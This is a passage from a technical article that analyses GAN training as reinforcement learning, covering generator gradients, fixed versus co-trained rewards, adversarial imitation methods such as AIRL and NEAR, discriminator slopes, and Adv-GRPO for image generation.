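The theorem applies to the whole value of the game, including the average over real data. The generator's term, E[log(1 − D)] over generated samples, has a total derivative of −0.197. The remaining −0.208 comes from the real-data term, because the discriminator's ratings of real samples also change. So the minimax generator follows the right gradient for reducing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but that gradient isn't the total derivative of its own average reward.

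The theorem also covers only very small steps. If the generator jumped from q = 0.5 to q = 1, V would fall by 0.203 with the discriminator frozen. Once the discriminator adapted, V would be 0.193 higher than before the jump.

The non-saturating loss, −E[log D], is different because the discriminator isn't at a stationary point of this loss. At q = 0.5, the derivative with D fixed is −log(0.583/0.375) ≈ −0.442, while the total derivative is −0.650, so the generator's update omits about a third of the slope. Differentiating −q(x) log D*(x) with respect to q(x) gives −log D*(x) + 1 − D*(x). Accounting for an optimal discriminator's response is therefore equivalent to replacing the reward log D with log D + D, which ranks samples in the same order.

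Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) identified the objective behind the partial gradient in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. They proved that if D is optimal for the current generator and stays fixed during the update, the gradient of the non-saturating loss equals the gradient of

KL(q‖p) − 2 · JSD(p, q)

where KL(q‖p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p. The proof splits log D into the logit, log(D/(1 − D)), and log(1 − D). With D fixed, the logit part of the loss has the gradient of KL(q‖p), and the other part has the gradient of −2 · JSD. In the two-output example, these contribute −0.847 and +0.405, which add up to −0.442.

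Arjovsky and Bottou point out that the KL(q‖p) term in this formula heavily penalises samples that look unlike the data but barely penalises leaving out parts of the data, which would explain why GANs often produce realistic samples with little variety. They also remark that the minus sign pushes the two distributions apart, which "seems like a fault in the update".

Shannon and colleagues accept the formula but reject the second conclusion. They note that the expression equals 2 · KL(m‖p), where m is the even mixture of p and q. This is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the minus sign is not a problem. The new form still penalizes missing parts of the data only lightly, so it supports the explanation for low variety.

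The result also qualifies a claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that the two losses have the same fixed point. This is true if the generator can match the data exactly, since both divergences are then zero at q = p. With a more limited generator, the divergences can have minima at different q. Shannon and colleagues tested this by fitting a single bell curve to data from a mixture of two, with five discriminator updates per generator update. Over 4,000 generator updates, the minimax loss brought the generator close to the minimum of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the non-saturating loss brought it close to the minimum of KL(m‖p). Runs with an exactly optimal discriminator gave the same result. The test confirms the mathematics for a generator with only two parameters, but doesn't show how closely large networks follow it.

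### Why average reward does not measure progress

In the standard reinforcement learning problem, the reward function is fixed, so a policy with a higher expected return is better, no matter when in training each return was measured. In a GAN, the generator's average rewards from different rounds come from different reward functions, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean the generator has improved.

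Suppose the two-output generator starts at q = 0.2 with an untrained discriminator that outputs 1/2 for everything. Its average reward, the average of log D, is −0.693, the same as at the equilibrium. By the time the generator reaches q = 0.5 and the discriminator has become optimal, the generator is closer to the data but its average reward has fallen to −0.760. The reward can also rise as the generator gets worse. Against the discriminator that is optimal for q = 0.5, moving from q = 0.7 to q = 1 raises the average from −0.672 to −0.539.

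In practice, the generator's average reward depends heavily on how much the discriminator has been trained. If the discriminator were always optimal, the average would indicate how closely the generator matches the data, since it peaks when the two match. Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the data), froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero in all three cases, even after 25 epochs, when the samples were remarkably good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 iterations. The average reward would therefore have dropped sharply during each test, although the generator didn't change.

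Shannon and colleagues warn that the non-saturating generator loss may not fall even when training is going well. They recommend plotting an estimate of the divergence itself, computed from the discriminator's outputs on both real and generated samples. The same discriminator can be used to estimate KL(p‖q), which helps reveal parts of the data the generator misses, and KL(q‖p), which helps track sample quality. These estimates depend on how well the discriminator has learned the ratio between the two distributions.

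## Whether the reward has to change

A reward that changes with every discriminator update is hard to optimise, and its average doesn't measure progress reliably. A fixed reward whose best policy matches the data would avoid both problems, but in the standard reinforcement learning problem, no such reward exists for most datasets. The short proof depends on assumptions that several training methods drop.

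### The argument against a fixed reward

In the two-output example, A makes up 70% of the data. If A and B have fixed rewards a and b, a generator that produces A with probability q gets an average reward of qa + (1 − q)b, which is linear in q. The best generator therefore produces only the output with the higher reward, or, if the rewards are equal, every generator is optimal. So fixed rewards can never make q = 0.7, which matches the data, the only optimum.

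With more states and steps, the expected return is still linear in the occupancy measure, and for any fixed reward at least one deterministic policy attains the maximum. A stochastic policy can at best match it.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a wider class of problems. In a convex Markov decision process (MDP), the goal is to find the policy that minimises f(d), where d is the occupancy measure and f is a convex function. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case where f is linear. In imitation, f measures the distance between d and the expert's occupancy measure. Lemma 1 of the paper states that, for some MDP and convex f, no fixed reward has exactly the minimisers of f as its optimal policies. The paper's example is the negative entropy of d, which is lowest when the policy spreads its visits as evenly as possible. Any fixed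 reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but a deterministic policy may not be able to spread its visits evenly.

The lemma shows only that such problems exist. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others singles out the expert's behaviour. The argument applies when the behaviour to be matched is random, as with a dataset of varied images.

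Zahavy and colleagues then rewrite the problem as a game. The Fenchel conjugate of f is f*(λ) = max over y of [λ·y − f(y)], where λ assigns a cost to each state-action pair. For a well-behaved convex f, taking the conjugate twice gives back f, so

min over d of f(d) = min over d, max over λ, of [λ·d − f*(λ)]

With λ fixed, the first player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ. The second player's best λ is the gradient of f at the current d, so the reward is −∇f(d), which changes with the policy unless f is linear.

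A GAN is a one-step instance. With an optimal discriminator, f(q) is 2 · JSD(p, q) − log 4, and its derivative with respect to q(x) is log(1 − D\*(x)). The dual game's reward is the negative of this derivative, −log(1 − D\*(x)), which is the minimax reward. If f is KL(q‖p) instead, the reward is log p(x) − log q(x) up to a constant, which is the optimal discriminator's logit. Zahavy and colleagues list Ho and Ermon's imitation method under KL(q‖p), but its cross-entropy loss corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The conclusion still holds because that divergence is also convex.

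Knowing the second player's final strategy wouldn't be enough either, because at a GAN's equilibrium the discriminator gives every sample the same reward. Zahavy and colleagues therefore keep both players learning and return the average of the policies from all rounds.

### Adding an entropy bonus

The proof needs the objective to be linear in q, and an entropy bonus removes that property. Let the fixed reward be log p(x), and add the generator's entropy H(q) = −E_q[log q(x)]. Then

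E_q[log p(x)] + H(q) = −KL(q‖p)

The right-hand side is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. In the two-output example, the fixed rewards are log 0.7 ≈ −0.357 for A and log 0.3 ≈ −1.204 for B. A generator that produces only A scores −0.357, one that produces A and B equally often scores −0.087, and one that produces A with probability 0.7 scores 0.

This is consistent with the lemma, which concerns only expected return. The entropy bonus is equivalent to adding −log q(x) to the reward for each sample x, and this term falls as the generator produces x more often. So part of the total reward still changes with the policy. But a generator that can compute its own probabilities can compute this part itself, without a second network or any data.

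The difficulty is then to learn log p. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, get an estimate from behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the expert's actions. They show that with a penalty for departing from some prior policy π₀, such as a uniform one, a cloned policy π_c is optimal for the fixed reward

r(s, a) = α log(π_c(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning on this reward then refines the cloned policy. This is useful because cloning errors build up and lead the policy into states that the demonstrations don't cover. In those states the reward should be zero for every action, so π_c has to fall back on the prior there, and Watson and colleagues design special network architectures to achieve this. The reward inherits whatever else the cloned policy got wrong.

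An image generator that can't compute log q(x) can't calculate its own entropy bonus either.

A fixed reward can also work without an entropy bonus if it depends on more than one output. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) point out that convex MDPs score the expected distribution of states, as if the policy ran infinitely many times. They show that if the objective instead scores a single run, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with an extended state. Suppose a generator produces ten outputs in a row, remembers them, and earns a fixed reward for ending with seven A's and three B's. Producing seven A's and then three B's is an optimal deterministic policy. An ordinary GAN generator has no such memory, because it draws each sample independently.

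The reward could also depend on the noise. If z is uniform between 0 and 1, and the generator is rewarded for producing A when z is below 0.7 and B otherwise, its optimal policy matches the data. But someone would first have to assign an output to each noise value, and a GAN is useful because it doesn't require this.

### Recovering a reusable reward

Adversarial training can itself produce a fixed reward as its end product. Ho and Ermon's discriminator can't serve as one, since it outputs 1/2 everywhere at the optimum. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead start from the discriminator of Finn and colleagues, which has the policy's own probability built in. Their method, known as AIRL, applies it to single state-action pairs:

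D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

The reward is again the discriminator's logit, f(s, a) − log π(a | s), so the policy maximises f plus an entropy bonus. When Fu and colleagues implemented the original trajectory-level version, it failed on all but the simplest of four benchmark tasks, because a discriminator over trajectories overfits easily.

When the policy matches the expert, f(s, a) equals log π_E(a | s), the log-probability of the expert's action. This is also the action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the state's overall value. It works as a reward in the training environment, but elsewhere it may only encourage the same actions, even where they no longer make sense.

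The underlying problem is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state, leaves the optimal policy as it was. Demonstrations therefore can't distinguish the original reward from the altered one, but the two may favour different behaviour once the environment's transitions change. AIRL gives this ambiguity a separate term:

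f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward to be reused and h accounts for the rest. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant under four conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the environment must be deterministic, and training must reach the optimal f. Chains of links must also join all the states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. As a partial converse, they prove that a reward that gives the right policy under every possible set of transitions must depend only on the state.

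To test whether a learned reward could be reused, they learned one in one environment and trained a new policy on it in another. A reward that depended only on the state transferred almost perfectly to a maze whose wall had moved. The new policy scored −8.8, against −8.5 for training on the true reward, while a reward that could also depend on actions led to a score of −31.2. The state-only reward transferred only partly to a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run before two of its legs were shrunk and disabled. It led to a score of 130, compared with 316 for the true reward and −59 for transferring the policy learned by Ho and Ermon's method.

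Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when no transfer is needed. On the Half-Cheetah running task, the state-only version scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840 and Ho and Ermon's method scored 1,643.

AIRL's reward still changes during training, and its final form can be hard to reuse. Fu and colleagues report that such a reward can lose the signal it gave an earlier policy, so it may work poorly for training a new policy from scratch. To reduce this effect, they train the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 iterations.

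### Making large policy updates safe

In *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, Arenz and Neumann (2020) keep the discriminator but change how the policy uses it. When adversarial imitation minimises KL(q‖p), the reward is the discriminator's logit, log p(s, a) − log q_old(s, a), where q_old is the occupancy measure of the policy whose samples last trained the discriminator. This reward is reliable only near that policy. In the two-output example with q_old = 0.5, the reward is 0.336 for A and −0.511 for B. A generator that fully optimises this reward produces only A, and its divergence from the data rises from 0.087 to 0.357.

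Arenz and Neumann add the old policy's log-probability to the reward, and an entropy bonus for the new policy π:

log p(s, a) − log q_old(s, a) + log π_old(a | s) − log π(a | s)

The two additions together penalise departures from the old policy. In a one-step problem, q_old and π_old are the same distribution, so they cancel and leave log p(x) − log q(x), which is the fixed reward with an entropy bonus described above. The generator in the example can then go straight from 0.5 to 0.7.

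With many steps, part of the reward still changes. The first three terms equal log π_E(a | s) plus log(p(s)/q_old(s)), which corrects for states that the old policy visits more or less often than the expert does. As the old policy's state distribution approaches the expert's, this correction goes to zero and the reward approaches log π_E(a | s).

The objective is a lower bound on −KL(q‖p) and equals it at the old policy. Any policy that improves the bound therefore brings the occupancy measure closer to the expert's, however large the update. Repeated improvement converges to a stationary point of the divergence. Unlike the usual adversarial convergence proofs, this one doesn't require small policy updates. Both kinds of proof assume an optimal discriminator, which Arenz and Neumann acknowledge is a very strong assumption.

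Arenz and Neumann also show that AIRL is an instance of their method. A strictly adversarial version would hold the discriminator fixed during the policy update, including its −log π term, but AIRL recomputes that term as the policy changes. Their result gives AIRL a better justification than the original, in which Fu and colleagues equated the discriminator's gradient with that of maximum likelihood. Arenz and Neumann find that the two gradients are equal only once the policy already matches the expert. The derivation by Finn and colleagues has a similar restriction.

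Arenz and Neumann's algorithm, O-NAIL, learns from recorded demonstrations without interacting with the environment. They compared it with ValueDice, an adversarial method for the same setting, on four simulated robot tasks. On one of them, ValueDice worked best with a single policy step per round, while O-NAIL worked best with 10,000. O-NAIL appeared to do better than both ValueDice and behavioural cloning, but they caution that they wanted to show that the method works under very different conditions, not that it has a practical advantage. O-NAIL also had to start from a policy trained by behavioural cloning. With random initial policies and the same settings, it failed to learn, since a well-trained discriminator gives little guidance when the policy and the expert have no behaviour in common. The theory covers only KL(q‖p), and each round still requires a new estimate of the density ratio.

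### Learning the reward before the policy

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) remove the discriminator in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*. They take pairs of successive states from an expert's recorded motions, add random noise, and train a network whose gradient points from the noisy pairs back to the originals. The network's output, called the energy, is high near the expert's motions and serves as the reward. They finish this training before reinforcement learning starts, so the policy can't influence the energy function.

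An energy function learned with little noise gives no useful guidance far from the data, and one learned with a lot of noise is imprecise. NEAR therefore learns the energy function at 50 noise levels. The policy starts with the noisiest level and moves to a finer one when its average return has risen enough, or back if the return falls. Switching levels makes the reward somewhat non-stationary again, and Diwan and colleagues observed drops in return when the level changed. They also subtract the policy's recent average from the reward and squash the result, so the reward the policy receives still depends on its progress.

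The comparison method was adversarial motion priors (AMP), which trains a discriminator on the same kind of state pairs. Both methods learned six humanoid motions, with five runs each. The pose error is the average distance from the expert's poses.

| Motion | Expert clips | NEAR pose error | AMP pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
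| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR came closer than AMP to the expert's smoothness on four of the six motions. It took longer overall, about 25 minutes for walking compared with 18 for AMP, because it also had to learn the energy function. An ablation that kept a single noise level, and so a single energy function, did about as well as the full method on simple motions (walking and running) but worse on the crane pose, with an error of 1.38 instead of 0.94.

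These results don't show that a fixed reward can match a distribution. NEAR's reward has no entropy term and the policy's action noise has a constant size, so the lemma still applies and the policy should favour the highest-energy motions over the expert's full mix. Pose error and smoothness measure whether the motions look right, not whether each occurs as often as in the data.

Diwan and colleagues also tested how steady AMP's reward was. They trained AMP on walking for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then stopped updating the policy and continued training the discriminator. The rewards for the unchanged policy varied widely, though less after longer training. This suggests that changes in the policy cause only part of the instability and that training the discriminator adds its own noise. However, they measured the variation across independent runs of the policy, which differ even under a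 fixed reward, so the test doesn't isolate the discriminator's contribution.

### Building the discriminator from the generator

A model that can compute its own probabilities can also act as the discriminator. In *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025), Zheng, Chen and colleagues start with a trained image model, freeze a copy q_ref, and let the copy supply the fake samples. The discriminator has no network of its own:

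D(x) = σ(log q(x) − log q_ref(x))

where σ is the logistic function and q is the model being trained. They train q with the usual discriminator loss on real images and the frozen copy's samples. Since the optimal discriminator is p/(p + q_ref), the loss is lowest when q = p. In the two-output example with q_ref = 0.5, the best discriminator rates A at 0.583, which corresponds to q = 0.7. The generator is correct as soon as the discriminator is, so no separate generator update is needed.

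In practice, large images have log-probabilities in the thousands, which would saturate the logistic function. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by a factor β, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, and put a separate weight on the fake samples. With a suitable weight, the optimum becomes

q(x) ∝ q_ref(x)^(1 − 1/β) · p(x)^(1/β)

For β below 1, this overshoots the data. With β = 0.5 and q_ref = 0.5, the optimal q is 0.845 instead of 0.7. If that model becomes the next frozen copy, the next optimum is 0.5 again. Fully optimising one round multiplies the error in the log-odds by 1 − 1/β, which is −9 at β = 0.1, so the errors would grow from round to round. Zheng and colleagues note that training gives useful gradients early but doesn't converge to the data. They use many short rounds, each starting from the best model of the previous round, so the target changes only between rounds.

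The Fréchet inception distance measures image quality by comparing statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match. It fell from 1.85 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and from 1.96 to 1.26 on 512-pixel ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, continued training by maximum likelihood brought no improvement. Each round took less than 1% of the original training iterations. The best results needed dozens of rounds, though about half of the CIFAR-10 gain came in the first. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the same objective to language models that generate text in a few denoising steps.

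The method requires probabilities that can be computed at least approximately. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, Zheng and colleagues use a bound on the log-probability instead. A standard GAN generator provides neither computable probabilities nor such a bound.

### The case for keeping a co-trained discriminator

One argument for adversarial training is that a discriminator is easier to learn than a model of log p. Arenz and Neumann note that two densities determine their ratio but can't be recovered from it, so estimating the ratio is the simpler problem. The results for NEAR fit this argument. NEAR trailed AMP most in pose error on the two motions with a single expert clip, and Diwan and colleagues attribute AMP's advantage there to its discriminator, which only has to classify, not model the expert's whole distribution.

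A changing reward can also correct errors. Suppose an estimate of p gives a third output, C, a probability of 10%, though C never occurs in the data. A generator trained on the fixed reward log p with an entropy bonus would produce C 10% of the time, and further training would not correct this. With a co-trained discriminator, C would appear only among the generator's samples, so the discriminator would learn to rate it near zero. But this correction may not last once the generator stops producing C, because of the forgetting that Fu and colleagues describe.

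Diwan and colleagues concede that the success of adversarial methods is partly unexplained. When they repeated Arjovsky and Bottou's retraining test on AMP, the retrained discriminator perfectly separated the policy's motions from the expert's within 75 iterations. A perfect discriminator should give the policy almost no useful reward, yet AMP performed about as well as NEAR. Diwan and colleagues suggest that the policy's constantly changing samples may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect during normal training, but they leave the question open.

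## What the gradient of the reward adds

Most reinforcement learners get one number for each action. A GAN's image generator also gets the slope of that number with respect to every pixel, because the discriminator is differentiable. This makes each sample far more informative, but how useful the information is depends on the discriminator's slopes, which classification training doesn't directly determine.

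### Two estimates of one gradient

Let r(x) = g(D(x)) be the reward for a fixed discriminator. The expected reward is J(θ) = ∫ q(x) r(x) dx, and only q depends on θ. Since ∇q = q ∇ log q, differentiating gives the score-function gradient, E_q[r(x) ∇ log q(x)].

One can also write J as an average over the noise, J(θ) = E_z[r(G(z))]. The distribution of z doesn't depend on θ, so the chain rule gives the pathwise gradient:

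∇J(θ) = E_z[(∂G(z)/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓ r(G(z))]

The pathwise form doesn't need the probabilities of the generator's outputs, but it needs derivatives of both the reward and the generator, so it can't be applied directly when the outputs are discrete tokens. When both the pathwise and score-function forms apply, their gradient estimates have the same expected value, but their variance can differ greatly.

Suppose the generator outputs x = μ + z, where z consists of d independent standard normal numbers and μ is learned. The reward is a·x, where the vector a has length 1, so the true gradient with respect to μ is a. The pathwise estimate from any single sample is exactly a, so its variance is zero. The score-function estimate multiplies the reward by ∇ log q(x) = x − μ = z. Subtracting the mean reward as a baseline, which doesn't change the estimate's average, gives (a·z)z. The expected squared length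 of this estimate is d + 2, so its total variance over all coordinates is d + 1, compared with a squared gradient length of 1. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has d = 786,432, and averaging that many samples would only reduce the noise to about the size of the gradient.

The example favours the pathwise estimate because the reward has the same slope everywhere. Suppose d = 1 and we add a fine ripple, 0.01 sin(1000x), to the reward. No reward changes by more than 0.01, so the variance of the score-function estimate stays at about 2. But the slope now varies between −9 and 11, which raises the variance of the pathwise estimate from 0 to about 50.

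Both estimates still average to 1 here, because the generator's noise is much wider than the ripple and smooths it out. Many image generators have no such noise in pixel space. If z has fewer dimensions than x, the samples lie on a lower-dimensional surface, so q has no density and the score-function gradient doesn't exist. The pathwise gradient still exists, but there is no noise to average the reward's slope in directions that lead off the surface.

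### When the differentiated function is an estimate

Some reinforcement learning methods also use pathwise gradients. Pfau and Vinyals compare GANs with deterministic policy gradients, a 2014 method by Silver and colleagues for continuous actions, and with SVG(0), which extends it to stochastic policies. Both methods train the actor by backpropagating the derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to the action. The true Q is unknown, so they differentiate a critic network fitted to observed rewards.

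The critic's errors do more harm when the actor follows the critic's slope than when the critic serves only as a baseline, as the mean reward did above. Even a bad baseline leaves the policy gradient unbiased, but following the slope of a wrong critic can lead to a policy that never explores properly and, as Pfau and Vinyals point out, fails to gather the data that would correct the critic.

A GAN generator has no such estimation error in the gradient of its current reward, because the discriminator is the reward. But the next discriminator update replaces that reward. To match the data, the generator needs the gradient of the density ratio p/q, which the discriminator only estimates, so in this sense the discriminator's gradient is no more exact than a critic's.

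### Values and slopes of the discriminator

The discriminator's loss depends only on its values at the training samples, so two discriminators that agree on the samples have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (Franceschi, de Bézenac et al., 2021) shows that if the discriminator can be any function and an optimal one exists, then there are infinitely many optimal discriminators, including some with no gradient and some whose gradients are uninformative.

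Ho and Ermon's imitation method trains the discriminator and the policy on the same trajectories, so the discriminator's loss constrains the values used in the policy gradient. A pathwise update on those samples would instead use the discriminator's slopes, which the loss doesn't constrain. If the generator's update draws fresh noise, as in the original GAN, even the values depend on how the discriminator generalises.

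Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a discriminator can be perfectly accurate and give the generator no gradient. Such a discriminator exists when the real data and the generated samples lie on surfaces with fewer dimensions than the space around them, and the surfaces don't align perfectly. Its slope is zero almost everywhere on both surfaces. A network that turns low-dimensional noise into images always produces such a surface, and there is good evidence that natural images also lie close to one. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) argues that training on a finite number of samples is a more direct cause of the zero gradient and makes it inevitable.

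In a simple case, the real data lie on a horizontal line at height 0 and the generator's samples lie on a parallel line at height δ. For any δ above zero, a discriminator can output 1 near one line and 0 near the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, log 2, whether δ is 1 or 0.001, so it doesn't fall as the samples get closer to the data.

A trained discriminator only approximates this perfect one. If its values and slopes are within ε of the perfect discriminator's, the gradient of the minimax loss is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M bounds how strongly the samples respond to the generator's parameters. In their retraining test, Arjovsky and Bottou also found that the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude over 4,000 updates of the new discriminator.

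The non-saturating loss fails differently because, when D is near zero, the generator follows the logit's slope at nearly full strength, even if that slope is meaningless. In the same test, the loss's gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and updates based on them clearly lowered sample quality. Arjovsky and Bottou model this by treating the errors in D and in its slope as independent noise. Each coordinate of the update is then a ratio of two random numbers centred on zero, which has infinite variance and no preferred direction. They concede that the independence assumption is too strong.

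Policy gradients have a similar problem. If the discriminator rates all the generator's samples equally, subtracting the average reward makes every advantage, and so the update, zero. Some methods also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can restore the size of the update without making it informative. Rewards of 0.0100 and 0.0102 then give the same advantages, −1 and +1, as rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes one method, VGPO, that changes the normalisation to keep the signal from vanishing when rewards are similar.

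### Noise, slope limits and network architecture

One remedy, proposed by Arjovsky and Bottou, is to add noise to both the real and generated inputs of the discriminator so that the two distributions overlap. In the two-line example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives the optimal logit a constant slope of δ/σ² towards the data. With δ and σ both at 0.1, the slope is 10. If σ is instead 0.01, the slope is 1,000 and D is about e⁻⁵⁰ at height δ. The minimax gradient then vanishes, while the non-saturating gradient is about 1,000.

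The generator's update must also pass through noisy samples. Otherwise the discriminator can fail to penalize errors that lie exactly on the generator's thin surface, and the generator can use those errors to lower its loss while producing meaningless samples. One can then gradually reduce the noise during training.

Another remedy is to change what the discriminator measures. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, which is δ in the two-line example. In *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) built a GAN on this distance and reported more stable training and learning curves that were useful for debugging. Their discriminator outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, but it must satisfy a Lipschitz constraint, which means that its scores for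 two inputs can't differ by more than the distance between those inputs. In the example, the best such function is a ramp with slope 1 from one line to the other, so it gives the generator a usable direction even when it separates the lines perfectly.

Gradient penalties limit the discriminator's slopes by adding their squared size to its loss, at real samples (the R1 penalty) or generated ones (R2). They also affect whether training converges. They matter here because the pathwise gradient uses these slopes, and the classification loss doesn't constrain them.

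Franceschi and colleagues dispute that a Lipschitz constraint is necessary. They note that image GANs trained adequately before anyone used one, which the theory of perfect discriminators doesn't explain. They argue that a real discriminator is a neural network trained for a limited time, so its architecture determines the values and slopes that the loss doesn't specify.

To make this precise, they study infinitely wide networks. The neural tangent kernel k(x, y) measures how much a training step on sample y changes the output at x, and in this limit it stays constant during training. The total change in the discriminator is then a weighted sum of k(x, y) over the training samples y. This sum is defined at every x, and for standard architectures it has a gradient almost everywhere.

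Consider a discriminator that is trained to maximise the difference between its average outputs on real and generated samples. If it restarts from zero before each generator update, the generator minimises the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average of k under the two distributions. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, this discrepancy doesn't saturate when the distributions are separate. The slopes also grow in proportion to the discriminator's training time, which is one reason to stop training it early.

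Franceschi and colleagues tested the theory on a target made of eight Gaussian clusters, moving the samples directly instead of training a generator. With the infinitely wide discriminator, the samples matched the target perfectly. Removing the discriminator's bias terms made the results worse, as the theory predicted.

However, their argument can't hold for the minimax loss when the discriminator is perfect. Such a discriminator outputs 0, its lowest possible value, on every generated sample, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. Architecture helps when the discriminator is imperfect, or when the generator uses a loss that doesn't flatten where the discriminator outputs 0. The analysis shows that slope limits aren't always necessary, but they may still be useful for finite networks that keep their weights from one round to the next.

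### The generator as a flow of samples

If the discriminator is only temporary, following its gradient can't be ordinary maximisation. Yi, Zhu and Liu (2023), in *MonoFlow*, instead treat each generated sample as a particle that moves in the direction in which the density ratio rises fastest:

dx/dt = h′(log(p(x)/q(x))) ∇ₓ log(p(x)/q(x))

Here h can be any increasing function, and its derivative h′ changes the particles' speed but not their direction at a given moment. The optimal discriminator's logit is the log-ratio, so training the discriminator estimates the direction of movement. One gradient step to bring the generator's outputs closer to the moved particles is the usual pathwise update.

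Yi and colleagues prove that if the ratio is exact at every moment, this movement never increases KL(q‖p) and brings q to p in the limit. The ratio must be updated as q changes, because particles following a frozen ratio would gather at its peaks, just as a policy that fully optimises a frozen discriminator does. In practice, if the generator takes small steps, a few discriminator updates can keep the estimate of the ratio approximately current.

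This explains why different generator losses work with the same discriminator. The speed factor h′ is the slope of the reward with respect to the logit. It equals D for the minimax loss and 1 − D for the non-saturating loss. Yi and colleagues fixed the minimax loss's weak early gradient on handwritten digits by adding a constant to the logit in the generator's loss. At D = 0.01, adding 5 raises the speed factor from 0.01 to about 0.60. With constants of 3 and 5, the generator produced plausible digits.

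They also argue that GAN training isn't divergence minimisation. In one experiment, they trained a two-dimensional Gaussian generator to minimise E_q[f(p/q)] for several functions f. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence and three others, the generator learned the data only if the gradient included the dependence of p/q on the generator, which GAN training omits. For KL(q‖p), it learned with or without that dependence. With a reward of (p/q)^1.5, which doesn't correspond to a divergence in this setup, the generator learned only when the gradient omitted the dependence.

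The experiment shows that when an estimated divergence is used as the generator's loss, the partial gradient won't necessarily minimise it. But it doesn't rule out that training with the usual losses follows the gradient of some divergence. Yi and colleagues also prove that for every increasing h, there is a divergence whose gradient flow moves the particles in the same way. For the minimax loss, this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which agrees with the envelope-theorem argument.

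### Adv-GRPO: a policy gradient for images

Images are continuous, so a generator could always use the discriminator's slope. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, nevertheless train an image generator with a policy gradient. Their method, Adv-GRPO, builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes the advantage of output i as

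Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Mao and colleagues justify their method by problems with existing rewards, not by the choice of gradient. Existing systems train image models on fixed scores, such as PickScore, a model of human preferences, or how accurately software reads text in the image. The generator learns to exploit these scores (reward hacking). A penalty for moving away from the original model reduces the problem but also limits improvement. Mao and colleagues noticed that existing reward models gave low scores to many high-quality reference images, so they retrained the reward model to tell reference images from generated ones.

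GRPO requires log-probabilities, but the base model, Stable Diffusion 3, normally removes noise by a deterministic procedure. Liu and colleagues explain that the earlier method Flow-GRPO solves this by adding random noise at each denoising step. Each step is then an action drawn from a Gaussian distribution, like x = μ + z above, so its log-probability is easy to compute. But the resulting training signal is weak, because the standard version applies one reward for the finished image equally to every step, although early steps set the layout and late ones set the details.

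The Gaussian example probably overstates this disadvantage, because each coordinate has its own parameter. If a single parameter moved x along a, the variance of the score-function estimate would be 2 for any d. Large networks share parameters across pixels, and Mao and colleagues train only a small set of added weights.

They built two kinds of discriminator. One is PickScore itself, which they retrain only when generated images start to outscore the reference images. The other places a small trainable classifier on top of DINOv2, a frozen network that extracts visual features, and scores both the whole image and random patches. They update this classifier ten times for every generator update. Each prompt has 16 generated images per group and eight reference images. The references come from another image generator, Qwen-Image, so the "real" data here are synthetic.

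With the co-trained PickScore reward, Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82 and well above the base model's 21.70. Human experts preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's in 70% of comparisons. When Adv-GRPO used the DINOv2 discriminator, they preferred its images to the base model's on aesthetics 72.4% of the time. Its text-rendering accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69, although the reward didn't measure it. Adv-GRPO won 66.3% of comparisons on quality and 75.2% on aesthetics against Flow-GRPO trained on a fixed DINO similarity score.

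These results show that a policy gradient can make good use of a co-trained image discriminator, but Mao and colleagues didn't test backpropagation for comparison. They report that generated images received higher rewards than the references throughout training. If those rewards came from the co-trained discriminator, it was far from optimal, since an optimal discriminator rates real samples at least as highly as generated ones on average.

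### Backpropagation through image and video discriminators

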